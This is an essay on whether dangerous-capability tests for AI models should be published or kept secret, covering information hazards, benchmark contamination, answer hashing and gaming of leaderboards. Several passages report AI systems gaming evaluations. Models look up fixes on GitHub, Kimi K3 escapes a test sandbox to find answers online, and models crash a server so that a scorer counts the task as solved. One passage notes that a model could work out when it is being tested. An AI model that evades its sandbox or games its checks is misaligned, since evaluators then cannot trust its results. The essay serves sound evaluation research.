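The online essay *Consider keeping your threat models private* argues for secrecy because descriptions of dangerous AI behaviour end up in training data, where they may make the behaviour more likely. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which training a model on documents about Claude cheating for reward roughly doubled how often it cheated. But the experiment used up to 112 million words of documents, far more than any tester will write about one threat, and Anthropic's standard later training cancelled the effect. The essay recommends secrecy only for threats that are new, hard to think of or exceptionally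 terrible.

None of these writers argues that a harness like Inspect should be secret. Shevlane and colleagues list four kinds of hazardous information (results, datasets, elicitation techniques and models deliberately trained to be dangerous), and general testing software isn't among them. Truong and colleagues describe unnamed people who think only secrecy can keep scores meaningful. If the reports relayed by Hsiao are right, the US government has gone further than any of these writers by telling its testers to stop publishing capability reports. The case for restricting the harness, the methods and the results together has few named defenders, and readers have to assemble most of it from arguments about the individual parts.

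### When a test becomes a training ground

One argument for restriction has become much stronger since 2023. A test with automatic scoring can train a model as well as measure it.

Many hacking challenges hide a "flag", a secret string of text, inside a practice machine. A model succeeds by submitting that string. A developer can therefore run a model through the challenges many times, keep the runs that found the flag, and train a model on them without anyone having to read or mark the runs.

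Zhuo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*. They had 658 challenges, of which two existing models solved 274. They kept at most two successful runs per challenge and trained other models on the resulting 486 runs. The training raised scores on three public sets of hacking challenges by up to 11.6 percentage points, a large gain from so few examples.

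*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, published in June 2025, used software to generate practice problems from 50 families of cryptographic algorithms. The researchers rewarded a model for solving them. The share of new problems it solved within eight attempts rose from 35% to 88%.

The training in the cryptography experiment improved the ability itself, not just scores on the test. A test could therefore stay accurate while helping to produce better hackers, which should concern a tester whose purpose is to prevent cyberattacks.

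*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) warns that the automatic check covers only the flag. If a model finds the flag through a shortcut, the developer may train the next model to take the same shortcut.

Training on public tests is now easy. *Harbor RL*, a customer guide from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the commands for downloading Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public benchmark, and training a model on it. It also explains how to use the benchmark as a test.

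Developers can also train a model in a known harness. *Polar* (2026) describes training a small model in four coding harnesses, and its score on a public set of programming problems rose under all four. The gains could be especially large when the model was unfamiliar with a harness, so it had probably learned something about using the tools as well as about programming. This may even be useful for a dangerous-capability test, because the tester wants to see the model at its best, and a model that can use the tools is less likely to fail because it mistyped a command.

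### How much is it worth to share?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for openness while ARC Evals was deciding what to release. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he favours sharing tasks, evaluation frameworks, results and even small improvements in agent design. He thinks most of the risk over the next few years comes from AI taking people by surprise, and that better public understanding of what models can do would make such surprises less likely.

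He also worries about an "overhang", in which developers neglect easy improvements to agents now and may then make them all at once later, when the underlying models are more powerful. He estimates that improving agents enough to speed up AI by a day now would slow later progress by about half a day. He makes a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress.

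Christiano made that guess in 2023. He expected research on agents to have "at best marginal relevance" for systems trained end to end, which learn from whether they succeed rather than relying on steps people designed. One commenter replied that the fastest route to capable agents was probably more end-to-end training in complicated environments. A lot of later work, including the cryptography experiment and the Thinking Machines guide, has taken that approach, and such training needs automatically scored tasks. Christiano's reasons for sharing results still look good to someone who wants fewer surprises, but his estimate now looks too favourable to sharing the tasks.

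Another commenter feared that companies would compete for the top score on ARC's test, and proposed publishing only the best performance on each task across all models. A reply on ARC's behalf noted that its report gave only the number of agents that had completed each task. Such figures let policymakers see how far the technology has advanced without ranking companies against each other.

### What developers already have

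One obvious argument against keeping the harness secret is that developers have plenty of others. Prime Intellect's *Overview* describes a toolkit for defining tasks, running agents on them, scoring the results and using the scores for evaluation or training. The company also hosts environments that users have built. NVIDIA has offered a similar product that can run thousands of environments at once, and used it to train its Nemotron models.

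Harbor, another public framework, also handles both training and evaluation. *Learning What vs. Learning How*, a study from November 2026, used it to collect training examples, train models by trial and error, and evaluate them. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Harbor* lets people run Harbor's tasks through Inspect. If AISI withdrew Inspect, developers would lose little more than convenience.

AISI has a good reason to keep its own hacking tasks secret while giving away the software that runs them, because a realistic practice network with a reliable automatic scorer is valuable to a developer. The cryptography researchers built their problem generator because training needs many tasks with objectively checkable answers, which cybersecurity datasets often lack. AISI itself offered up to £15,000 for a single successful task.

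The danger of publishing also depends on the subject. Companies have a commercial reason to train on good hacking tasks, but none to train a model to help with biological weapons. With biological weapons, the worry is that a malicious group will fine-tune a model whose weights anyone can download. Such a group probably has less expertise than a leading AI company, so it could gain much more from a published dataset or elicitation technique.

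### The points in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk is worth accepting for the sake of public accountability. Most of it turns on questions of fact:

- **How much harm could published test material do?** If questions about pathogens add little to what is in textbooks, the main remaining reason to hide them is to keep the scores accurate. If they supply a missing step, or good training data, even releasing them after the test is too risky.
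- **How fast do public tests stop measuring?** Full openness is practical only if testers can write new questions at least as fast as developers wear out the old ones.
- **Do secret tests stay secret in use?** A test that leaks to the companies and stays hidden from everyone else would be the worst of both worlds, since the only people able to check it would be the ones with a reason to game it.
- **What does a public harness give away?** Developers already have similar software. But they might still learn something from the particular harness that a government uses, and so might a model that is trying to work out whether it is being tested.
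- **Can outsiders trust a result without seeing the test?** AISI's division is much easier to defend if a published design and some independent checking are enough. If they aren't, there is a case for releasing at least the less dangerous questions, even though those tests would wear out sooner.

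## How much harm published test material could do

One reason to hide questions about pathogens is that somebody might use them to do harm. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named several ways true information can be dangerous, and three of them apply to tests. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop alone. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something, even if information about it is already public.

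A test's questions and its answer key carry different hazards. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can help a burglar open a particular make of safe. In one question, a drill keeps stalling at the second steel plate, and the model has to explain why. A burglar who reads only the question learns that people get stuck at the second plate, which is an attention hazard. The answer key shows how to get through the plate, which is a data hazard.

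Publishing the grading rubric can do more harm than publishing the answer key. If the rubric gives one point for the right drill, one for cooling it and six for the angle, the burglar can see which step matters most. If it deducts points for common mistakes, the burglar also has a list of what to avoid.

Publishing the simulated network used in a hacking test would let attackers practise on it as often as they liked. How much this would help them depends on how many real networks still have the same flaws. If the flaws are old and most organisations have fixed them, an attacker gains little by studying the simulated network, although a developer might still use it to train a model.

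Results can also help a burglar. If one model opens eight safes in ten and the others open one or two, he knows which to use. AISI avoided this problem in 2024 by using colours in place of the models' names. Results go out of date quickly because companies keep releasing new models and changing their safeguards, but a good answer about a safe stays useful for as long as people own the safe.

### Why a collection can be worse than its sources

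Bostrom argues that publishing the answers can be harmful even if they are all in library books already, because an attacker has countless options and doesn't know which are worth pursuing. If 10,000 papers touch on a subject and 50 of them contain something a malicious group needs, one person reading a paper an hour would need about five years of full-time work to read them all. With a list of the right 50, that person would need little more than a week.

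A good test is a list of this kind that experts have checked. It is also meant to cover the whole subject, so its questions together may outline the work, even if each is harmless alone.

There is some evidence that drawing attention to a weapon can lead a group to pursue it. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) cites a magazine article on al-Qaeda's computer files, which suggests that the group took up biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly said how easy they were to make. This is a single anecdote about public warnings, which reach far more people than a benchmark does.

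Trying to keep information secret can also draw attention to it. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. He warns that officials have often used secrecy to serve themselves, and he thinks the best response to an information hazard is in many cases to do nothing.

### Why one biology test is public and another is restricted

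WMDP, the set of multiple-choice questions in AISI's public collection that test hazardous knowledge, shows how a test maker can publish on a dangerous subject. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) give two reasons for releasing it. Governments and AI companies were using private tests that covered a narrow range of misuse, which held back other researchers. Researchers also needed a public test of "unlearning", the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model.

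The makers sorted knowledge into three levels. They treated general biology as harmless and instructions for making a weapon as off limits. Their questions covered the level in between, which is knowledge that leads up to the dangerous kind, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. They removed any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped to check the set against US export controls. The test cost more than $200,000 to develop.

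Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish and used them as a private test. Two open models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This suggests that a tester can learn roughly what it wants to know from safer questions. But with only 122 questions, chance could move a score by about 8 percentage points either way. The same people also made both sets in the same format, so the match may not hold for longer and more practical tasks.

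Publishing WMDP did help research on unlearning. The researchers' method cut one model's biology score from 76% to 31% (guessing would get 25%). But when they fine-tuned another model on hacking material after applying the method, its hacking score recovered. The method is therefore much more useful to companies that keep their models' weights private than to those that release them.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the Center for AI Safety were more cautious with the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. They published a paper about the test but restricted access to the questions. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) describes 322 questions about practical laboratory work, developed with 57 expert virologists. Many of the questions came from problems in the virologists' own experiments.

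The makers' announcement, *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, doesn't explain the restriction. The reason is probably that expert troubleshooting, which the announcement describes as inherently dual-use, helps legitimate research but could also help somebody cause serious harm.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers one model's performance on the VCT, describes the test as excluding explicitly hazardous material. WMDP's makers also removed such material, but they published their test.

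The most likely explanation is where the answers come from. WMDP's makers drew many of their biology questions from papers that anyone can read. The VCT's makers wanted questions that nobody could answer with a quick search, and they seem to have succeeded. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while human experts score about 60% on WMDP, according to AI Frontiers. Some of the gap in scores may come from the format or from mistakes in the answer key. Still, the VCT's answer key probably contains a lot that even experts would struggle to find online.

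Questions whose answers nobody can look up test a model better, but they are also more harmful to publish.

SecureBio's *2025 in Review* also lists the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test among its non-public benchmarks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, biosecurity experts chose the pathogens in that test for their potential use in weapons. An attacker who saw the list of pathogens, even without any questions, would learn which ones the experts worry about.

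In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) compare the two tests. They consider the VCT much more informative about real-world risk than WMDP, the public test, because the VCT tests practical know-how that matters for working with animal pathogens. Many WMDP questions remind them of a science quiz. They think a model with a low score on either test probably adds little risk, but a high score on multiple-choice questions doesn't show that an amateur could make a weapon with the model's help.

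Ho and Berg also doubt that information hazards explain all the secrecy around companies' own tests. In 2025 Anthropic ran a trial to measure how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People using only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was five times that, or 125%. The scale may go above 100%, but Anthropic didn't publish the range of possible scores. It is hard to see how a terrorist would use that range, though Anthropic had a much better reason to withhold the grading rubric.

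### Publishing the questions and hashing the answers

As a compromise, Bricman proposes publishing the questions in plain text and the answers only in scrambled form. Websites protect passwords in a similar way. A website can store a hash of your password, which is a string of characters that a formula produces from it, instead of the password itself. The same password always gives the same hash, but nobody has a practical way to run the formula backwards.

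Take the leap-year question from earlier, with the answer 31622400. The procedure, which Bricman calls hashmarking, goes like this:

1. An expert writes the question and the answer, and hashes the answer together with the text of the question. Including the question stops an attacker from preparing one list of hashes and using it on the whole test.
2. An auditor sends the question to other experts. They hash their own answers in the same way, or leave a blank if they aren't sure.
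3. The auditor keeps the question if enough experts answered it and their hashes agree. The auditor never sees an answer.
4. The auditor publishes the question and the agreed hash.
5. A developer puts the question to a model, hashes the reply together with the question, and checks whether the result matches the published hash.

Hashing lets the developer score the model without receiving the answer key, but answers have to match exactly. If the model replies "31,622,400", with commas, the hash is completely different and the answer fails, unless everybody has agreed to strip out the commas first. Hashing works for a number or the standard name of a chemical, but it can't grade a laboratory protocol because two good protocols will never match word for word. It also can't identify answers that are partly right, as AISI's grader had to do in chemistry and biology.

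An attacker can also hash possible answers until one matches, so the protection depends on how many plausible answers there are and how long each guess takes. Bricman suggests a deliberately slow formula, which he estimates would take one core of a home computer's processor about a minute per guess.

| Plausible answers | One guess a second | One guess a minute | One guess a minute on each of 1,000 cores |
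|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (a multiple-choice question) | 4 seconds | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| 10,000 | Under 3 hours | About 7 days | 10 minutes |
| 1 billion | About 32 years | About 1,900 years | About 2 years |

Hashing therefore doesn't protect the answers to multiple-choice questions, and it gives little protection to answers that come from a list of common chemicals. It works well only if the answer is short and very hard to guess.

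Language models make guessing easier. If the right answer is among a model's hundred best guesses, a single processor core checking one guess a minute will find it in under two hours. The matching hash then identifies the right answer, which the model may not have been able to do on its own. Bricman acknowledges this weakness, but argues that the attack only has to take enough computing to put people off. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2023, because better models need fewer guesses.

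The questions also remain readable, so they can draw attention to dangerous topics, and the hashes may attract people who enjoy cracking codes. Bricman suggests mixing in many less sensitive questions as false leads. But if only 10% of the questions are dangerous, a model could score 90% without getting any of those right.

### Rebuilding a tool from its paper

Hashing protects an answer only if an attacker can't work it out from the question. Developers who publish a paper about a tool but withhold the tool face a similar problem, because someone may be able to rebuild it from the paper. In October 2026, researchers from AISI and SecureBio reported how well AI coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from published descriptions (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026, *ReproBAIT*).

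These tools perform tasks such as designing proteins. Some developers keep the code private for commercial reasons, and others because they worry about misuse. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* recommends tiers of access based on each tool's risk. Those tiers work less well if an outsider can read the paper describing a tool and ask an AI agent to build a copy.

The researchers gave four agents the training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor, and either the paper's abstract or the full paper. The agents had no internet access. They tried to rebuild three tools, making three attempts with each amount of information. The researchers then compared each copy with the original on one measure of performance:

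- **A closed-source tool for designing molecules:** All four agents roughly matched the original, with average scores between 99% and 102% of its score. The measure was whether the molecules were chemically valid, which is a low bar.
- **A protein design tool of medium complexity:** With the full paper, the best agent averaged 109.5% of the original's score and the weakest 76.7%. A score above 100% means that the agent had optimised for this measure, not that it had built a better tool overall.
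- **The most complex protein tool:** No agent clearly succeeded. One scored about as well as the original, but only by looking up known protein structures instead of designing new ones.

The average attempt cost between $13 and $31, depending on the tool.

The extra detail in the full paper made surprisingly little difference. It raised the average score on the medium tool from 84.5% to 92.2%, but didn't help with the molecule tool, where the agents had almost no room to improve. For the most complex tool, the scores varied too much to tell whether it helped. A developer would have gained little protection by publishing only the abstract.

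The experiment may overstate what agents can do with an unfamiliar tool. The medium tool is well known and its code is public. An automated reviewer found possible signs in 17 of 24 attempts that the agents remembered it, compared with 3 of 24 for the closed tool. The agents also received the training data, which somebody copying a secret tool might not have. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding a tool's code is not enough to control who can use its capabilities, and they suggest more research on controlling the data.

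In another study announced the same day, AISI found that filtering the training data of open protein models was an effective safeguard, but that fine-tuning might undo it.

The rebuilding study is a little awkward for AISI, which publishes much of the design of its tests but withholds the questions. Could an agent recreate a secret test by reading about it?

A detailed enough description of a hacking test might let a developer build a similar practice network and train a model on it, though the study didn't try this. Such a network is made of software, and an agent can check automatically whether an attack on it works.

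A biology test is different because, although an agent could easily write questions in the same style, somebody would have to check the answers, which might take laboratory work. An agent that could reliably get them right without help could already provide the information in the answer key to a malicious user who asked. The danger would then come mainly from the agent, not the published design. Recreating the test also wouldn't reveal which questions AISI uses, so secrecy would still help to keep the scores accurate.

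Testers should therefore be more careful about describing a hacking environment in detail than about explaining how they chose their biology questions, unless those choices came from sensitive risk modelling.

### How much is already public?

Much dangerous biology is already in scientific journals, so one could argue that hiding test questions achieves little. Li and colleagues relied partly on this argument when they published WMDP. They included some knowledge about building pathogens because an unskilled person could easily find most of it online. The argument is fairly strong for WMDP, apart from the attention hazard, but it is weak for the VCT because expert virologists with internet access got most of the questions wrong.

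A newer version of the argument is that the information is already in the models, so an answer key seems less important if anyone can ask a chatbot. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the VCT and beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties.

But a company can train its chatbot to refuse and can ban a user who keeps asking, while nobody can recall a published file. The answer key should also be much more reliable than o3, which got more than half of the questions wrong. A novice would find it hard to tell which of o3's answers to trust.

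Another objection is that test material is only text, so a leaked answer key would not provide hands-on skill or access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg discuss both as obstacles that existing tests barely measure.

Text can still help. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with AI models as with the internet alone. AISI also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. An answer key may not help as much, because a novice can tell a model what went wrong and ask what to do next, whereas an answer key only covers problems that somebody else had.

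### What would settle it

In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* stated that research on whether AI increases biological risk was at an early stage and often speculative. AISI's laboratory work has improved on that research, but comparing AI with the internet doesn't show how much harm publishing a test would do.

A better experiment would give three groups of novices the same task with a harmless microbe. All three would have the internet and an AI model. The second group would also have the questions and answers from a test about that microbe, and the third would have the questions without the answers. If the second group did no better than the first, the answer key would probably not be very dangerous. If the third group did better than the first, the questions alone would be a hazard.

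This would be expensive, because the researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%. The results would also be hard to apply to real attackers. As Ho and Berg point out, a study that provides a laboratory may overstate the help that people would get without one, while a short study may understate what a determined group could do with more time.

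Testers could first collect some evidence that is easier to gather. Without releasing any of its 2024 chemistry and biology questions, AISI could publish the share that its human experts got right with web search and the share that freely available models answer correctly without refusing. The information hazard is a weak reason to keep a question secret if both experts with a search engine and public models can easily answer it, and a much stronger reason if neither can. Experts would still have to review the whole set before AISI released any of it, because questions that are harmless one at a time can be dangerous together.

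## How public tests lose their value

Some questions are harmless to publish but still worth hiding, because a test may stop measuring much once developers have seen it. Suppose a tester publishes 100 hacking challenges with their solutions. A model's score on them can then rise faster than its ability to hack, by any of four routes:

| Route | How the score rises | Does keeping the challenges secret stop it? |
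|---|---|---|
| Items in training data | The model learns the solutions from web pages that its developer collected | Yes, for as long as they stay secret |
| Training on similar tasks | The developer trains the model on thousands of other challenges of the same kind | No, if the developer knows or can guess the kind |
| Selection by score | The developer tries many versions of the model on the test and releases the one that did best | No, if the developer can enter many versions and see their scores |
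| Looking up answers | The model searches the web during the test and finds a solution | Mostly, unless the answer is online for some other reason |

Training on similar tasks is the hardest of these to judge, because it can improve the ability the test measures, as it did in the cryptography experiment. The score misleads when the model has mainly learned tricks that work only on the challenges. Truong and colleagues point out that developers only need to know the type of task to train this way, and a tester who explains a test's design usually reveals it.

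### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024, is the best-documented case of a public test losing its value. Each problem comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the code from before it was fixed, and has to write a fix. Software then checks the fix with tests that the model can't see.

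For about 18 months, most AI companies reported their scores on SWE-bench Verified. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped doing so, and it advised others to stop too.

One reason was contamination. OpenAI had noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that setting.

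OpenAI then had GPT-5 spend up to 15 turns on each problem trying to get three other models to reveal what they had memorized. The three were a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification number.

It is harder to tell how much this inflated the scores, because OpenAI didn't publish the share of problems that each model remembered. But 31 problems out of 500 are worth 6.2 percentage points, and the best score had risen by only 6.0 points in the six months before the announcement, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Even if models solved only some of the 31 from memory, that could explain a good part of the apparent progress.

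The other reason had nothing to do with leaks. OpenAI took the 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%):

- In 49, the hidden tests insisted on details that the description never mentioned, such as the name of a function, so they rejected fixes that worked.
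- In 26, the tests checked for extra features that the description didn't ask for.
- The other 7 had assorted faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems that were hard for o3. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the test's 500 problems. If no model could solve them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and the best models were already close to that.

Keeping the test secret would have prevented the contamination only if the projects had been secret too, since the fixes were in public code. It would not have prevented the faults, which three experts had missed when they vetted every problem in 2024.

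OpenAI recommended a newer public test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After another audit, the company estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If 30% of the problems are broken, a model that scores 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken problems have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes. In other cases, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

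OpenAI now wants more tests whose tasks experts write privately, although it admits that this takes a lot of work. It also advises anyone who publishes a test to password-protect it, and developers to filter out files that contain canary strings.

### Choosing the luckiest version

Secret questions do not protect a test against a developer who enters it many times. Chatbot Arena is a good example because users write its questions live, so no company can know them in advance.

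A few companies could nevertheless test unreleased models there privately and withdraw any score they didn't like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes one company that tried 27 private versions before releasing a model that took second place in the ranking. The researchers also entered identical copies of one model and got different scores, so a company could improve its position by entering the same model twice and keeping the better result.

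Luck alone can raise a company's best score by several points. Suppose a company has 27 versions of a model, all equally good, and each would get 70% right in the long run. The tester gives each version 500 new questions. A typical score will be about 2 points away from 70%, but the best of the 27 will average about 74%. With only 100 questions each, the best will average about 79%. The company can truthfully report that score, but the version that earned it would probably score about 70% if tested again.

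The simplest remedy is to limit how many versions a company may enter, or to publish the score of every version. A tester can do either without revealing a question. On a dangerous-capability test, where a company may prefer a low score, it would release the version that happened to score lowest. If the test is public, the company can make that choice privately, and the tester will never learn about the other versions.

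Chatbot Arena also helped some companies train on similar tasks. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the two companies that received the most data from the site each got about a fifth of it, while 83 models with open weights shared less than a third. Training on such data raised performance on ArenaHard, a test made from the same kind of questions, by as much as 112% in relative terms, enough to lift a score of 20 to about 42. The researchers regard this as fitting models to the Arena rather than improving them in general.

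### Models that look up the answers

During SWE-bench Verified runs, CAISI caught models getting the fix by looking at later versions of the code on GitHub or installing them. This led to a successful solution in at least 0.1% of the logs. That rate hardly affects a score, but it includes only the cheating that CAISI found, and models are getting better at finding things. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, drew scrutiny in August 2026 after it escaped from a test sandbox to find a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

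A secret question does not help much if the answer is public. If a tester builds a secret hacking task around a real flaw in well-known software, somebody may have already explained online how to exploit it. The tester has to write an original task, block internet access or check the logs afterwards. Moonshot checked the logs on a test of financial analysis and gave a score of zero to competitors' runs in which the model looked up the reference answers. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, considers the rule reasonable but notes that Moonshot stood to gain from applying it.

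The highest rate of cheating that CAISI reported was on CVE-Bench, which it lists as an internal benchmark. Models were supposed to exploit a particular flaw in a server. In at least 4.8% of the logs, they instead crashed the server with a generic attack, which the automatic scorer counted as a success. This didn't require a leaked answer, so keeping the test secret could not have prevented it.

### What a gap between two scores can show

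The cleanest way to detect leaked items is to write new questions by the same method as the public ones, keep them secret and give the model both sets. If the sets are equally hard and the model does much better on the public one, some of the public questions were probably in its training data.

An easier method is to compare old questions with recent ones. Truong and colleagues cite a 2023 example in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and none out of ten recent ones. If the two groups had been equally hard for the model, the chance of all ten successes falling among the older problems would have been about 1 in 185,000. The recent problems may have been harder, but they would have had to be much harder to explain the difference.

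Most gaps are less dramatic, and then the number of questions matters. Suppose a model gets 80% on 500 public questions and 70% on 500 secret ones. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary by luck, is

√(0.8 × 0.2/500 + 0.7 × 0.3/500) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 points.

The 95% interval around the 10-point gap runs from about 5 to 15 points, so the gap is real, but its size is uncertain.

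With 100 questions in each set, the standard error is 6.1 points and the interval runs from about −2 to 22, so the same 10-point gap could easily be luck. Adding public questions barely helps. With 500 public questions and 100 secret ones, the interval still runs from just above 0 to nearly 20, because most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller set.

A tester needs about 290 questions in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points, and about 1,100 for a gap of 5 points. Needing this many questions is a problem for expensive tests.

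A gap too large to be luck may still arise because the secret questions are harder or the tester used different settings. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt that the developer had supplied. Evaluators also use different versions of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's has 500 problems, CAISI's has 489 and Epoch AI's has 484. In February 2026, Epoch AI also made a major upgrade to its software for running the test, so scores from before and after the upgrade may differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

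A tester can check whether the two sets are equally difficult by giving both to an older model trained before the public questions came out. Suppose the older model gets 64% on the public set and 60% on the secret one. Difficulty then seems to explain 4 points of the newer model's 10-point gap, which leaves 6 for contamination. But the older model's scores add uncertainty. With 500 questions in each set, the interval for the remaining 6 points runs from roughly −2 to 14, and is slightly narrower if both models struggle with the same questions. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but it can leave the tester unable to tell whether contamination raised the newer model's public score.

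Comparing a model's scores on public and secret tests cannot detect training on similar tasks. If a developer trains a model on thousands of hacking challenges, the model's scores on the public and secret challenges will rise together, leaving no gap between them.

### CAISI's public and secret programming tests

CAISI has published several comparisons between SWE-bench Verified and PortBench, its secret test of rewriting programs in another language. These are the results from its GLM-5.2 report of July 2026, with standard errors:

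| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (secret) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% ± 1.8 | 78.0% ± 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Mythos Preview | 89.6% ± 1.4 | 80.1% ± 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1% ± 1.5 | 60.7% ± 4.0 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% ± 2.8 | 43.8% ± 5.4 | 29.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% ± 2.0 | 41.7% ± 4.5 | 33.6 |

The 95% interval for GLM-5.2's gap is about 24 to 43 points, so luck can't explain it. Readers could easily conclude that the two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, owe their public scores to leaked answers.

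A lower score on PortBench than on the public test is not good evidence of contamination. The public test involves fixing a fault in a Python project, while PortBench involves rewriting a whole program, and nobody matched the two for difficulty. In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI also tested GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model, which scored 73% on the public test and 41% on PortBench, almost the same as the Chinese models. The most likely explanation is that PortBench is much harder than the public test for all but the strongest models. Opus 4.8 also scores much lower on PortBench, where it loses badly to GPT-5.5 despite beating it on the public test. It may have benefited from contamination, or it may be better at fixing code than at translating it.

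The secret test is more useful for checking developers' claims about their models. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at programming, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched models about two months old, while in CAISI's tests it matched one about eight months old.

Secrecy explains only part of that difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro also trailed Opus 4.6 on CAISI's hacking test, CTF-Archive, which is public. It scored about 32%, compared with about 46% for Opus. DeepSeek did not include the test in its own report. Developers can choose which tests to report and which version of a model to enter, and these choices can make a model look better even if every score is genuine. CAISI committed to its list of tests before it saw the results, and any evaluator can do the same with public tests.

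### When a model looks safer than it is

Leaked answers can cause a false alarm on a dangerous-capability test, but making a model look safer than it is would be a more serious error. A developer can cause that error by training the model to refuse the public questions or by using unlearning to remove the answers.

A small set of secret questions is enough to expose crude suppression. If the model scores 20% on 500 public questions and 70% on 30 secret ones, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 33 to 67 percentage points. Detecting slight inflation takes 1,100 secret questions, but a tester who can't produce that many can probably still produce 30.

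Suppression that covers a whole type of question is harder to catch, because the model will also do badly on secret questions of that type. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how this could mislead a tester. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking, but it refused none of ten less obviously malicious tasks that involved building a working exploit. A tester who used only the first kind of request could have written hundreds more in secret and still been reassured.

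CAISI partly addresses this problem by measuring ability and refusals separately. For its ability tests, it used versions of the leading American models without the outer filters that normally block dangerous requests. But the models kept whatever they had learned about refusing, so a refusal could still look like a lack of ability unless somebody read the transcripts.

### How much hacking skill did Moonshot remove?

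Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 after trying to limit the model's hacking ability. It planned to publish the weights, and AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". An outsider would want to know whether Moonshot reduced the model's hacking ability or only its score on one kind of test.

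Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training. Maier explains that the model's hacking ability rose steadily during that training, even though Moonshot hadn't set out to teach it. The company traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

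Moonshot then ran an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code that the model chose. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%. Constantin also reports scores on the same test of 33.3% for Kimi K3 and 85.7% for a rival open model from DeepSeek.

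The comparison between the two versions is valuable because it isolates the effect of the cuts, and few companies publish one. The extra training raised the score over Kimi K3 by 57.2 points without the cuts and by 47.7 points with them. Removing the security material therefore prevented only about a sixth of the improvement, and the remaining gain presumably came from the model getting better at programming in general.

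The cuts may have had no effect. The four scores match 19, 17, 7 and 18 tasks solved out of 21, but they also fit a test with 42 tasks, 63 or many more. If there were only 21, the two versions differed by two tasks, which could easily be luck. With 210 tasks, the interval for the 9.5-point drop would run from about 3 to 16 points, and the effect would be fairly clear.

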